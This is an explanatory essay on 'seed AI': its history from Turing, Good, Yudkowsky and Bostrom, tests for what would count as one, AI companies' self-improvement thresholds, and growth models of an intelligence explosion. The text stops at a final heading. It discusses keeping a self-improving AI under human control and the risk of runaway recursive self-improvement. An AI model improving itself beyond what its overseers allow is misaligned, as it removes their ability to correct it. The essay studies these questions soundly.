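# Seed AI: what it is, what would count as one, and how near it is

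## What is a seed AI, and where does the idea come from?

A seed AI is a program that can grow into a far more capable one, either by improving itself or by making the discoveries needed for improvement. The program people build is much smaller and weaker than the final system, most of which no human designed.

Suppose a team writes a program of modest ability that can read and edit code, and gives it a copy of its own code. On its first pass, the program finds that it keeps solving the same sub-problem from scratch. It adds a store for old results, runs the altered copy on test problems, and keeps the change because the scores rise. This is ordinary tuning, but it also makes the altered copy a slightly better programmer. The copy can now work out how its own planning routine works, which the original could not, and it rewrites that too. The next version finds faults in the way it learns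 from examples. The original program is a seed AI if each round keeps making further rounds possible, until the result is very different from anything the team wrote. If the improvements stop after the third round, the team only has a well-tuned program.

### From the child machine to the seed

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed to save labour by programming a child's mind instead of an adult's and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain had "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He wanted a machine that could pass for a person in written conversation, and he doubted that it would need more than about a billion binary digits of storage. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people would have needed fifty years to write that much, even if they never threw anything away.

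Turing required only that the starting program be able to learn and that it and its teacher be able to communicate in both directions. He left open how much to build in: the child machine could be as simple as possible or have a complete system of logical inference. The experimenter would do the redesigning, teaching one child machine, seeing how well it learned, and then trying another. This resembles evolution but is faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a fix. Turing also suggested that the machine might use scientific induction to work out its own rules about which methods of reasoning to prefer, and he thought such choices separate a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one. Even so, his machine learns but does not redesign itself.

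The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) that people could set a "good enough" machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. In his better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess what principles its machine-designed successors would use. It would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile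 enough to tell us how to keep it under control, a condition quoted in full in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* organism.earth's collection of quotations from the paper includes Good's forecast that such a machine would more likely than not exist before the year 2000.

Good's 1965 paper requires the starting machine to be better than everyone at everything before the process begins, whereas his 1959 paper requires only that it be good enough at designing machines, even if it is hopeless at everything else. The later idea of a seed descends from the 1959 version.

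The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, who claimed to have coined it in a mailing-list message, *Re: AI* (Yudkowsky, 1999). He defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It would redesign itself to be more intelligent, use that added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it reached the limits of its hardware or could build new infrastructure by nanotechnology. Six months later, Yudkowsky (2000) advertised a paper on how to build a seed AI, writing in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* that "The theory of general intelligence has arrived."

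His claims soon became more sober. The title of his 2001 design document, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, put general intelligence first. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Milestones for GISAI*, set very modest first milestones. The parts would work in isolation, and then they would work together to produce a single thought choreographed by the programmers. A few months later, Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI:This is how we do it*, guessed that general intelligence would take 80% of the effort of building a seed AI, making it self-improving would take 10%, and making it "Friendly", his word for an AI whose aims are safe for people, would take the last 10%.

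*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002), a chapter printed in 2007, gives the fullest account. Yudkowsky defined a seed AI as an AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. He argued that it could not begin as an unintelligent core and make itself intelligent. It would need all the main parts of a mind from the start, however crude, and even a "complete but imbecilic mind" could serve as a frame for further work. His reason was that an AI needs intelligence to improve its own intelligence, and the weaker it is, the smaller the pieces of itself it can understand. A young seed AI would therefore have to work on small components, using simple measures of performance that the programmers supply.

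He also sketched how the division of work between the programmers and the AI might shift. At first the AI contributes no more than an optimizing compiler, a program that translates human-written code into machine instructions and makes the result run faster. Next it improves a handful of components, but too few to speed up the project. Then it takes over a significant share of the labour, while the programmers' creativity still drives nearly all the progress. Later still, its improvements are of the same kind as the programmers' but not as good. On this account, self-improvement is a late benefit of having built an intelligent program, and "not a cheap way to achieve AI".

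The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term to a much larger audience in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he presented the seed AI as a variation on Turing's child machine. Both learn new content, but the seed AI can also change its own architecture, the overall design that does the learning. Bostrom asked whether people could build a seed AI, the only stage they design themselves, and set its initial conditions so that an intelligence explosion would be survivable. His question makes the AI's aims a requirement alongside its ability, as Good's docility and Yudkowsky's Friendliness had done.

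### A program that rewrites itself and a program that discovers

In the sense used from Yudkowsky to Bostrom, a seed AI works on its own design. The image of a seed also fits an adaptable algorithm that makes new scientific and mathematical discoveries from limited data, computing power and human help, although Yudkowsky's definition does not cover this. In this second sense, the seed grows knowledge. The limits matter because a program that needs huge numbers of measurements and a staff of experts for every result may be useful, but the experts produce much of the new knowledge.

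Turing's comparison of minds to atomic piles fits the discoverer fairly well. In a pile below critical size, a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away; in a large enough pile, the disturbance keeps growing. Turing thought most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few are supercritical and turn one idea into a whole theory, with secondary and more remote ideas. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical, which in this sense does not require it to alter its own program.

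Good's observation that designing machines is itself intellectual work connects the two senses. How to make a system learn more from less data, for example, is an open scientific question, and a program general enough to make discoveries in many fields could work on it. If the program also has access to its own design and enough computing power to test its findings, it can use them to improve itself.

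The argument holds only if all of its conditions are met. A program might find excellent proofs, where a computer can check each step with little computation, and still be no use at AI research, where an experiment may take weeks on expensive machines and give an unclear result. The argument depends heavily on the program's ability being general, and a string of successes in mathematics does not by itself establish that. A program might also be good at AI research but have owners who never let it change its own design.

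The dependence also runs in the other direction. A program can tidy its own code with well-known methods, but those eventually run out, and then it has to discover something new about how to build minds. Yudkowsky made this a separate stage, at which the AI can invent and test new algorithms, but cautioned that the algorithms it invents may not be better than the ones its programmers already have.

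Discovery and self-redesign can each exist without the other. In human science, knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, but the brains that do the work have stayed essentially the same. Yudkowsky called processes like this weakly self-improving, and kept "strongly self-improving" for those in which the gains also raise the intelligence of whatever is producing them. An AI could follow the human pattern indefinitely, proving new theorems without changing its own design. An optimizing compiler run on its own source code does the opposite, rewriting itself without learning anything. The result is a faster compiler, but running that compiler on the same source brings almost no further improvement, because it applies the same optimizations as before. Some early programs fell in between, among them Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's system that modified its own rules of thumb.

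### Neighbouring terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence means one far above them. Both terms describe a level of ability, whereas "seed AI" describes what a program can turn into, so a system can be a seed AI without having reached either level, or reach either level without being a seed AI. Hall (2007), in *Self-Improving AI*, argued that AGI does not imply unlimited self-improvement. If humans can eventually build an artificial mind equal to their own, that mind could build another at the same level, but it does not follow that either the humans or the machine could keep building more capable minds without limit.

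People do conflate "seed AI" with "AGI". The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of the later debate took place, defines a seed AI as an AGI that recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention. The entry gives the Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a self-rewriting program, as a rigorous specification. It also describes a seed AI as probably starting with minimal intelligence, which nearly contradicts the usual meaning of AGI. The definition makes sense if "general" refers to the kind of program and not to its level of ability, which is how Yudkowsky used the word. In his usage, a seed has the working parts of a general mind, but all of them may be poor.

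So a seed may begin far below human level in most things, but it is less clear how uneven its abilities can be. Good's 1959 wording allows a machine that is superb at designing machines and incompetent at everything else. Yudkowsky thought that a system needs broad intelligence from the start to understand its own design, hence his 80%. The disagreement is about whether a system can be much better at AI research than at other things.

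A seed AI is supposed to start recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI system's improvements also make it better at making further improvements. Yudkowsky described self-improving programs that don't meet this definition, because they need exponentially more computing power to find each further improvement of the same size, and the improvements are always of the same few kinds. Even a real gain in intelligence may let the AI go back and improve one component without leading to further gains. Self-improvement is recursive only when gains regularly let the AI find improvements that its earlier version could not have found.

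An intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-feeding rise in machine intelligence to far above the human level, is one possible outcome of recursive self-improvement. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a 2012 defence of the idea, Muehlhauser and Salamon required only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans, so an explosion in their sense could eventually stop. Recursive self-improvement does not guarantee even this weaker kind of explosion, since it could be slow. Yudkowsky himself wrote that the growth of human culture gives no grounds for expecting growth to be at least exponential early on, or at most exponential later.

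### The parts of a present-day system

Yudkowsky pictured a seed AI that would read and rewrite its own source code. The systems now relevant to the question are instead closer to the vast artificial neural circuitry that Good expected. They also confirm Turing's remark that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what was going on inside it.

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the predictions improve. Nearly all of the model's ability lies in those weights. The code that runs it is comparatively short, and reading it reveals little about why the model is good at chess problems or bad at arithmetic. "Rewriting its own source code" therefore no longer refers to a single activity.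 A model might help to change the code that trains its successor, the training data, or the software that surrounds the model.

That surrounding software, called the harness, is ordinary code that gives the model tools, a memory and repeated attempts. A model alone turns text into more text, but in a harness that runs the programs it writes and returns the error messages, it can work on a problem for hours. Because the harness is readable code, it is the part a model can most easily rewrite, and rewriting it doesn't change the weights.

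An evaluator is a program that scores proposed solutions. If the task is to write a faster sorting routine, the evaluator runs each candidate, checks that the output is in order, and times it. A search program can then produce thousands of candidates and keep the best without human review. Yudkowsky expected a young seed AI to depend on nearly the same thing, a clear-cut measure supplied by its programmers. Evaluators have the same limitation as that measure, because many worthwhile questions have no such test.

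Developers also use evaluators in training. They give the model a problem with a checkable answer, such as a sum or a piece of code that must pass certain tests, and let it make many attempts. The evaluator marks the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The method needs no human example of a good solution, so in principle it can take a model beyond what its teachers know how to do. Its weakness, which Turing had already noticed, is that rewards and punishments convey little information. He wrote that if a teacher can use nothing else, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments applied, so a child would have to be punished many times to learn a poem. Training a language model on text first partly avoids this problem, because the model has already learned a great deal before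 the marking starts.

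## What would count as having invented one?

A seed AI in the discovery sense is an adaptable algorithm that makes new discoveries from limited resources, including human help. This definition is useful only if each clause comes with a test that a real system could fail. Otherwise, it can be read loosely enough to include a pocket calculator, which has multiplied many pairs of numbers that nobody had multiplied before, or strictly enough to exclude every machine, since every machine has had some human help.

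### Adaptable

Great skill at a task is poor evidence of adaptability. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that developers can make a program more skilled without making it more adaptable, by building in knowledge of the task or by giving it more training data. For example, a table could store millions of situations from a video game with the right move for each, and handle a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited data the table could play that game very well, but it would be no help with the next game. Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 were fairly similar. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, beat top players after 45,000 years' worth of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions within days found strategies that reliably beat it.

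Chollet instead defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. Leaving out the weights and averages, each task contributes:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

He took the last three quantities from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Each quantity is expressed as a fraction of the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Priors are how much of that program the learner's starting state already supplies. Experience is how much relevant information, new to the learner, arrives during training. Generalisation difficulty is how much of the shortest program is still missing even given the learner's starting state and the simplest program that does perfectly on the training examples. If two learners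 reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, and both start with a tenth of the solution, a learner that takes in another four tenths during training scores twice as high as one that needs another nine tenths.

Generalisation difficulty is the least intuitive of these. The shortest rule that fits past data can leave out information needed for new cases. In Chollet's example, a learner sees two points on a line, one at −0.75 labelled "false" and one at 0.15 labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits both is "true if above zero". A third point, at −0.1, is then labelled "true". The short rule gets it wrong, while a longer program that stores the first two points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

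Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program in general, so the formula can guide the design of tests but can't produce an actual score. Chollet also did not offer it as the only correct definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. That is enough for judging a seed AI, because efficient learning is the part of intelligence it needs.

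A fair test therefore uses a kind of problem that is new to both the system and its developers, who might otherwise have solved it themselves and built in the answer. Nobody may alter the system while it learns. Passing once isn't enough. Each puzzle in ARC, Chollet's set of grid puzzles, gives a few before-and-after examples, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Reasoning models score close to the maximum on the first version, and *PotARCin* (2026) uses that version to test whether a model that solves a puzzle has learned a rule it can reuse on closely related puzzles. A seed AI also has to keep what it learns, so its tenth problem in an unfamiliar field should take it less effort than its first.

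Wang (2019) set stricter conditions in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, where he defined intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". The machine must manage its own fixed capacity and handle tasks that can arrive at any moment, have time limits, and be about anything. On this view, an ability that never changes is the opposite of intelligence, so a sorting program has no intelligence at all, even though it never makes a mistake.

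Wang counted the attempt to adapt, not the outcome, so a system that adjusts sensibly to its past still qualifies if the future turns out differently. That standard is too lenient here, because a program that reasons impeccably but never discovers anything is not a seed AI. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks slightly more weight, but a test for seed AI has to give it a lot.

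### Algorithm

This clause excludes brains and research institutes because nobody can copy them, even though they make discoveries. A practical test is whether the system still works when people move it to other machines without the original team.

Deciding what to count as part of the seed is harder. Chollet separated a learning system from the "skill program" it produces. For a game-playing network, the training procedure is the system and the finished network is the skill program. With a language model, the candidate seed could be the finished model and its harness, or the whole training procedure. If the seed is the training procedure, the training text counts as experience. If it is the finished model, much of the same text counts as priors, because its contents are already in the weights. Priors and experience are both in the denominator of Chollet's formula, so a developer can't avoid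 counting the data by defining the seed differently.

Wang's system, NARS, works by combining fixed inference rules that he wrote, and those rules are an algorithm in the ordinary sense. Even so, NARS changes with experience and may handle the same problem differently the second time. Wang can seem to deny that an intelligent system could be an algorithm because he contrasted intelligence with computation, but by computation he meant a repeatable procedure that turns inputs into outputs. A seed AI can qualify without a fixed method for any particular kind of problem.

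### New discoveries

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used "discovery" for any advance in public knowledge, including inventions and more efficient versions of algorithms. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as an advance. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) acknowledges that the significance of a new result is hard to assess, and that where a single number measures progress, this is usually because answers are easy to check. Any practical test will therefore tend to favour mathematics and faster code over biology. One crude way to screen out trivial results is to wait and see whether other researchers use them.

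Being first isn't quite the right requirement. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen distinguished novel ideas from originary ones. A novel idea is one that nobody had before, while an idea is originary for anyone who reached it without copying it, even if a thousand others had it earlier. His example is a child who, in his view, forms the concept of a chair largely on their own and only afterwards attaches the word "chair" to it. That concept is originary for the child but not novel.

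On this account every novel idea is originary, since nobody can copy what does not exist. But when an idea has parts, its novelty shows only that something in it was original, not how much. A system might copy the question, the concepts and the method from published papers, supply only the last step, and still produce a new idea.

The distinction also suggests a quicker test. Examiners could train a model only on physics written before 1905 and see whether it can work out special relativity. The answer would be originary though not novel, and the examiners would already know whether it was right. They could run the test on hundreds of old results without waiting for new ones. They would have to keep later writing out of the training data, which is difficult. Asking the question would also give the model a hint, because knowing where there is something to find is a good part of many discoveries.

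### Limited resources

The natural standard for "limited" is what a good human research group would need to get the same result. Chollet recommended comparing systems only over the same range of tasks, at a fixed level of skill and with similar prior knowledge. Data, computing power, money and human help then need to be measured separately, because a system can use little of one and a lot of another.

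Data includes everything the system has ever learned from, not just what it received for the problem at hand. Language models need a lot of data to reach a given level of skill, and Benson-Tilsen lists this poor sample efficiency among his reasons for thinking that they may lack the makings of a strong mind. Abram Demski, who argues for shorter timelines in the same exchange, points to the BabyLM Challenge, whose entrants train models on about as much language as a person learns from. Entrants roughly matched GPT-2, a model from 2019, by changing the design a little and going over the same text more times. The extra passes take more computing power, so part of the saving in data is a trade of one resource for another.

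Chollet's formula leaves out computing power. He listed it as a possible addition, and distinguished the computation needed to acquire a skill from that needed to use it. As the formula stands, a learner that used a century of supercomputer time to study a dozen examples could score very well.

Money differs from computing power because prices fall and much of science needs laboratories. A program too expensive to run in 2026 could become affordable in 2030 without any change to its code. Another program might need little computing power but a billion dollars' worth of experiments.

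Human help is the easiest of the four to overlook. METR quotes several developers who report discoveries made with almost no expert prompting. In one report, an Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician told the company's model Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, and left the mathematical choices to the model. METR cautions that such an instruction can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the answer. A better test would give the system a field instead of a problem and count the hours of expert time behind each result that outsiders accept.

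Of the four, human help probably matters most for a seed AI. A rich company can buy more data and more chips, but if every result takes a month of an expert's time, the supply of experts limits how fast discoveries can come.

### Hard cases

Biological evolution produced human brains and other remarkable inventions without human help, but it used a planet and billions of years. Wang excluded it from his definition because its changes do not depend on experience. Variations arise first, and later conditions determine which survive. Whether evolution counts as an algorithm is also unclear. A program that varies and selects is easy to write, but *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, an essay by Benson-Tilsen, predicts that a big simulated evolution would at first produce "basically nothing". Biological evolution took place in a rich world, and nobody knows which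 parts of that world a program could leave out.

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a mathematical description of an ideal learner with unlimited computing power. At each step it considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. In principle this makes superb use of data, but AIXI is uncomputable, so no machine can run it exactly and it isn't strictly an algorithm. Researchers have built computable approximations, one of which had some success at a simplified Pac-Man. Shane Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and thought that adding resource limits to that definition was "either superfluous, or wrong". They may be right about the definition, but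 an invention has to run on a real machine. AIXI also falls short as a seed AI in Yudkowsky's sense because its mathematics treats the learner as outside its environment, so it can't consider that something might alter it.

A program that enumerates all proofs, by contrast, fits on a page. It lists every string of symbols in order of length, checks whether each is a valid proof from the chosen axioms, and prints those that are. It uses no data, and given unlimited time it would prove every theorem that has a proof, including those that mathematicians have failed to prove for centuries. But with an alphabet of fifty symbols, there are nearly 10¹⁷⁰ strings of only a hundred symbols, compared with perhaps 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Nearly everything the program prints is worthless, so someone would have to pick out the useful results. It also doesn't learn from the proofs it finds,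 so finding later ones gets no easier.

AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. It rediscovered chess openings without seeing any human games, so they were original to AlphaZero but not new to the world. For chess it played about 44 million training games, generated on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. A person playing ten games a day would need about twelve thousand years to play that many. DeepMind trained it separately for each game. Chollet said in 2019 that he knew of no use for AlphaZero outside board games. DeepMind has since used the design to find faster ways of multiplying matrices, but its engineers, rather than AlphaZero, adapted the design for that task.

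AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, most of which nobody had measured, so it adds to knowledge. It needed relatively little computing power, but it learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over about fifty years. At a commonly cited figure of about $100,000 per structure, repeating that work would cost some $17 billion. People would have to redesign and retrain AlphaFold before it could answer a different kind of question.

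A human child learns a great deal from little data, on a brain that uses about twenty watts. Chollet accepted that children start with useful assumptions about objects, other agents, small numbers and space, but argued that genes carry too little information for vast amounts of specifically human knowledge. His argument weakens the case, which some would make, for counting evolution's billions of years as part of the child's learning. The child still needs years of care and teaching, and nobody can copy the child's mind onto other hardware.

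The hardest case is a language model whose problems are chosen and answers checked by experts, because it can produce real discoveries without it being clear how much of each is its own. It adapts within a conversation, but its weights normally stay fixed afterwards. The sensible experiment is to remove the experts one job at a time. The model didn't need experts to choose its problems if it still finds good results without them. But if its results turn into plausible errors once nobody checks them, the model and its checkers were making the discoveries together.

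| Case | Adaptable | Algorithm | New discoveries | Data | Computing power | Money | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological evolution | Yes, slowly | Not one anyone can run | Yes | Fail | Fail | Not applicable | Pass |
| AIXI | Yes | No, uncomputable | In theory | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass, once someone sets its reward |
| Proof enumerator | No | Yes | Yes, buried in trivia | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
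| AlphaZero | Partly | Yes | Within each game | Fail | Fail | Pass for a large company | Mostly pass |
| AlphaFold | No | Yes | Of one kind | Fail | Pass | Fail, counting the laboratories | Fail |
| Human child | Yes | No | Not yet | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Language model with experts | Partly | Yes | Yes | Fail | Fail | Depends on the problem | Fail |

No case passes every column, but the standard isn't impossible to meet. Children who grow up to be scientists would pass nearly every column except "algorithm", so the definition roughly describes a scientist that people can copy.

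### The thresholds that companies and forecasters use

AI companies also set thresholds for self-improvement, but these measure something narrower. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties safeguards to levels of capability. A model that reaches the High level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development. These definitions come from OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was revising the framework, so the definitions may change.

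For self-improvement, a model counts as High if it helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024. It counts as Critical if it is a research agent better than human scientists, or if it lets the company keep up, for several months, a pace at which a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

The speed-up is the closest of these to the older idea of a seed AI, because it measures actual growth. It doesn't limit data, computing power or money, and it tests adaptability only within AI research. It also doesn't isolate the AI's contribution, since a company that bought far more chips might move faster too. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critical post, objects that the framework leaves "generational improvement" and "several months" undefined, and that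 about three years' worth of progress could build up before the threshold is met. Seven months at five times the normal speed would produce nearly that much. The post proposes halting when a model can complete tasks that take a skilled person two months, with a 50% success rate measured by an independent body.

According to the same post, Anthropic's threshold is a twofold acceleration, or two years of progress in one. This threshold gives an earlier warning than a fivefold one, but a twofold acceleration is harder to distinguish from the effect of a good year or a larger budget. Both thresholds cover the same clauses.

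OpenAI's "research intern" and "automated researcher" are goals rather than safety limits, and they come closer to the clause on human help. In its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*, OpenAI defined the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction, while "people still set our research priorities". This definition leaves the choice of problems to people. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in 2025 that the automated researcher would carry out larger research projects on its own. That covers discovery and much of the human help, but again sets no limit on what the work may cost. Counting labour is a poor substitute for either definition because it doesn't show who had the ideas. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported the company's claim that its agents do three days' work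 for every one that its human researchers do.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, uses an "automated coder" as one of its milestones. This is a system that could replace all the human programmers at a leading AI project. It would remove the need for one large piece of human help, but it wouldn't have to have research taste, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments are worth the effort. It could therefore meet the milestone and might still never have an original idea about how minds learn.

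OpenAI's latest proposal, which News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) dates to 30 November 2026, calls for industry-wide thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of ten is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and proposes using it alongside other evaluations. One advantage is that laboratories can compute it without arguing over what a generation is. But perplexity doesn't directly test whether a system meets any clause of the definition. Chollet's complaint about skill gained from more data also applies in full, because more training text lowers perplexity whether or not the model has become a better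 learner.

All these thresholds suit large companies working on AI. If a small group's program taught itself chemistry from a few textbooks on one workstation and then found a new reaction, the group would have a much better claim to having invented seed AI. But it would probably meet none of the thresholds until it used the program for AI research.

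## Why would such an invention speed up later progress?

A program that taught itself chemistry would speed up chemistry. If its owners then set it to work on AI research, it could start the loop of recursive self-improvement, which is the main reason for treating a seed AI as a turning point. The argument that the loop ends in an intelligence explosion needs four premises:

1. AI systems can do AI research.
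2. Better AI systems do it better.
3. Each improvement adds enough research ability to outweigh the greater difficulty of finding the next one.
4. Nothing else, such as a shortage of chips, holds the process back.

Progress keeps accelerating as long as all four are true. In 1965, Good stated little more than the first two before concluding that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) objects that an explosion might not follow even if machines did all the research, because good ideas might run out faster than the machines improve.

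AI systems already do part of the work at the companies that build them, so the first premise is at least partly true. The second is nearly true by definition, although a model can get better at most things without getting better at research. The serious disagreement is over the third and fourth premises.

### Returns on reinvested intelligence

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the third premise as a ratio:

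rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people do all the work, optimisation power depends on their number and skill. Once the AI does most of it, optimisation power rises with the AI's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. Because intelligence has no agreed unit, the ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance helps clarify the dispute but can't be used to settle it.

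The philosopher David Chalmers's version, the proportionality thesis, holds that within a certain class of systems, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Suppose each AI designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. The fiftieth successor is then more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first AI. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the series levels off about 21% above its starting point, even though each AI still builds a better one.

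In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked the same question in terms of investment: if an AI uses its added intelligence to become more intelligent, how large is the return? Like Turing, he compared the process to an atomic pile, in which each neutron leads to an average of k new neutrons. In the first self-sustaining man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. With the same k and no need for the late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a reaction therefore depends on how soon the return arrives as well as how large it is.

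Yudkowsky described three scenarios for AI, depending on the value of k. If k is below one, there is a "fizzle", in which most search problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain, so millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than a single copy. If k is just above one, AI gradually raises the growth rate of a world economy that still contains billions of people. If k is far above one, there is an explosion.

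He defended the idea of an explosion partly by pointing to evolution, which did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this argument "incredibly oversimplified", and it is weak evidence about AI, because different things are difficult for evolution and for engineers. He also conceded that nobody understands thinking as well as the physicists in Chicago understood uranium.

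### Chollet's objection

In a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet argued against the idea that intelligence can amplify itself in this way. In his view, a person's ability to solve problems depends on a body, an upbringing, and a civilisation full of books, tools and other people, as well as a brain. Most people with extraordinarily high IQs do not make extraordinary discoveries, he argued, because their circumstances limit them more than their brains do. An AI with a better "brain" and the same surroundings would soon meet the same limits.

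Chollet also argued from the history of science, which already improves itself because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, and these lead to more discoveries. Yet he judged that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the fifty years before, despite a huge increase in the number of physicists. He concluded that self-improving systems make roughly linear progress because greater difficulty and the effort of coordinating more people offset the gains.

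Chollet's argument from surroundings supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew. A chimpanzee raised in a human home has much the same surroundings as a child, but it does not learn physics. Some differences between brains evidently matter a great deal, even if the difference between a clever person and a very clever one matters less. A language model has also learned a good deal of civilisation's knowledge from its training text, and its owners can run many copies that work together.

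Yudkowsky gave the best reply to the historical argument before Chollet's essay appeared. He pointed out that people could not use the gains from science to build better brains. The loop Chollet examined therefore lacks the step that the argument for an explosion depends on.

This reply does not refute his evidence that progress gets harder, and economists have found similar evidence. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady growth has required ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Whether automated researchers could multiply faster than the difficulty rises is a quantitative question.

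### The growth model

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) starts with a toy example in which the hardware never changes. One AI writes one research paper a month. After two months, its two papers have made the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling in efficiency takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen. Two AIs need three months to write the six, and four AIs need four and a half months to write the eighteen, so progress slows down. If the second doubling takes only three papers, two AIs finish it in a month and a half, so progress speeds up. If each doubling keeps taking one and a half times as many papers as the last, it takes three quarters as long. Progress keeps a steady pace if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

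The general version uses A for software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given stock of chips can do, and R for research effort:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but if λ is 0.5, it raises the rate by only 41%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers improve software 29% more slowly after each doubling of A.

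While people do the research, R grows only when companies hire. If AI does all of it on fixed hardware, R is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers. Putting A in place of R gives:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

The growth rate therefore rises with A if λ is greater than β. The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research, which are the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, stays exponential if r is 1, and slows if r is below 1.

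Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. The table shows what this means when β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months.

| λ | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.07 | 11 months | 7 years |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 3 months | 3.7 years |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.71 | 8 days | 1.7 years |

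Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. The first two rows are on opposite sides of the threshold, yet the first takes less than twice as long as the second to reach ten doublings. Progress that eventually fizzles can still be fast for a while. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, AI capacity grows about thirtyfold in the first year.

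The speed depends on the individual values of λ and β, not only on r. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.25, r is again 2, but each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last instead of 0.71. Eth and Davidson leave duplicated work out of their projections, which amounts to setting λ at 1. They acknowledge that this makes both explosions and fizzles look more dramatic.

### Why growth would have to stop

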